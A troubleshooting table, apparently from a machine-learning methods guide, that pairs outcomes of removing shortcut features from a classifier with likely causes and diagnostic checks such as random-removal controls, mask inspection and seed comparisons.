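| No change on familiar or shifted data | The model never used the pattern; a redundant pattern replaced it; the retraining was too weak | Add and remove the pattern in single inputs, using the old and new models. If only the old one responds, look for a substitute. If both do, retrain more layers or edit more of the data |
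| Accuracy falls on familiar data and rises on shifted data | The correction worked; deleting any material would have helped | Compare with the random-removal control over several seeds |
| Accuracy falls on both | The pattern was core; the masks hide part of the object; the mask reveals the label in training | Inspect a sample of masks, try more generous ones, and train a classifier on the masks alone |
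| Attributions move into the mask, but shifted accuracy stays low | The shortcut also lies inside the mask; only the attributions changed | Predict the shortcut from the masked inputs, then count switched predictions |
| Shifted accuracy rises, but attributions stay outside the mask | The mask is a poor yardstick; the attributions are misleading | Repeat the shifted test on another source and change the outside region directly |
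| One group improves and another gets worse | A second shortcut remains; some edits changed the correct label | Report every combination of shortcuts and inspect a sample of edits |
| The gap between clean and shortcut inputs closes, but accuracy on both is low | The correction damaged the class | Compare clean accuracy with the original model's, then weaken the correction |
| Validation accuracy is high and shifted accuracy is low | The validation data share the shortcut | Choose the settings and the stopping point on separate data where the shortcut fails |
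| Known shortcuts no longer matter, but accuracy is poor on a new source | Nobody has identified the remaining shortcut; the new source differs in other ways | List how the sources differ and test each difference by editing inputs |
| Results vary widely between seeds | Different runs learned different rules | Run more seeds and count switched predictions in each |
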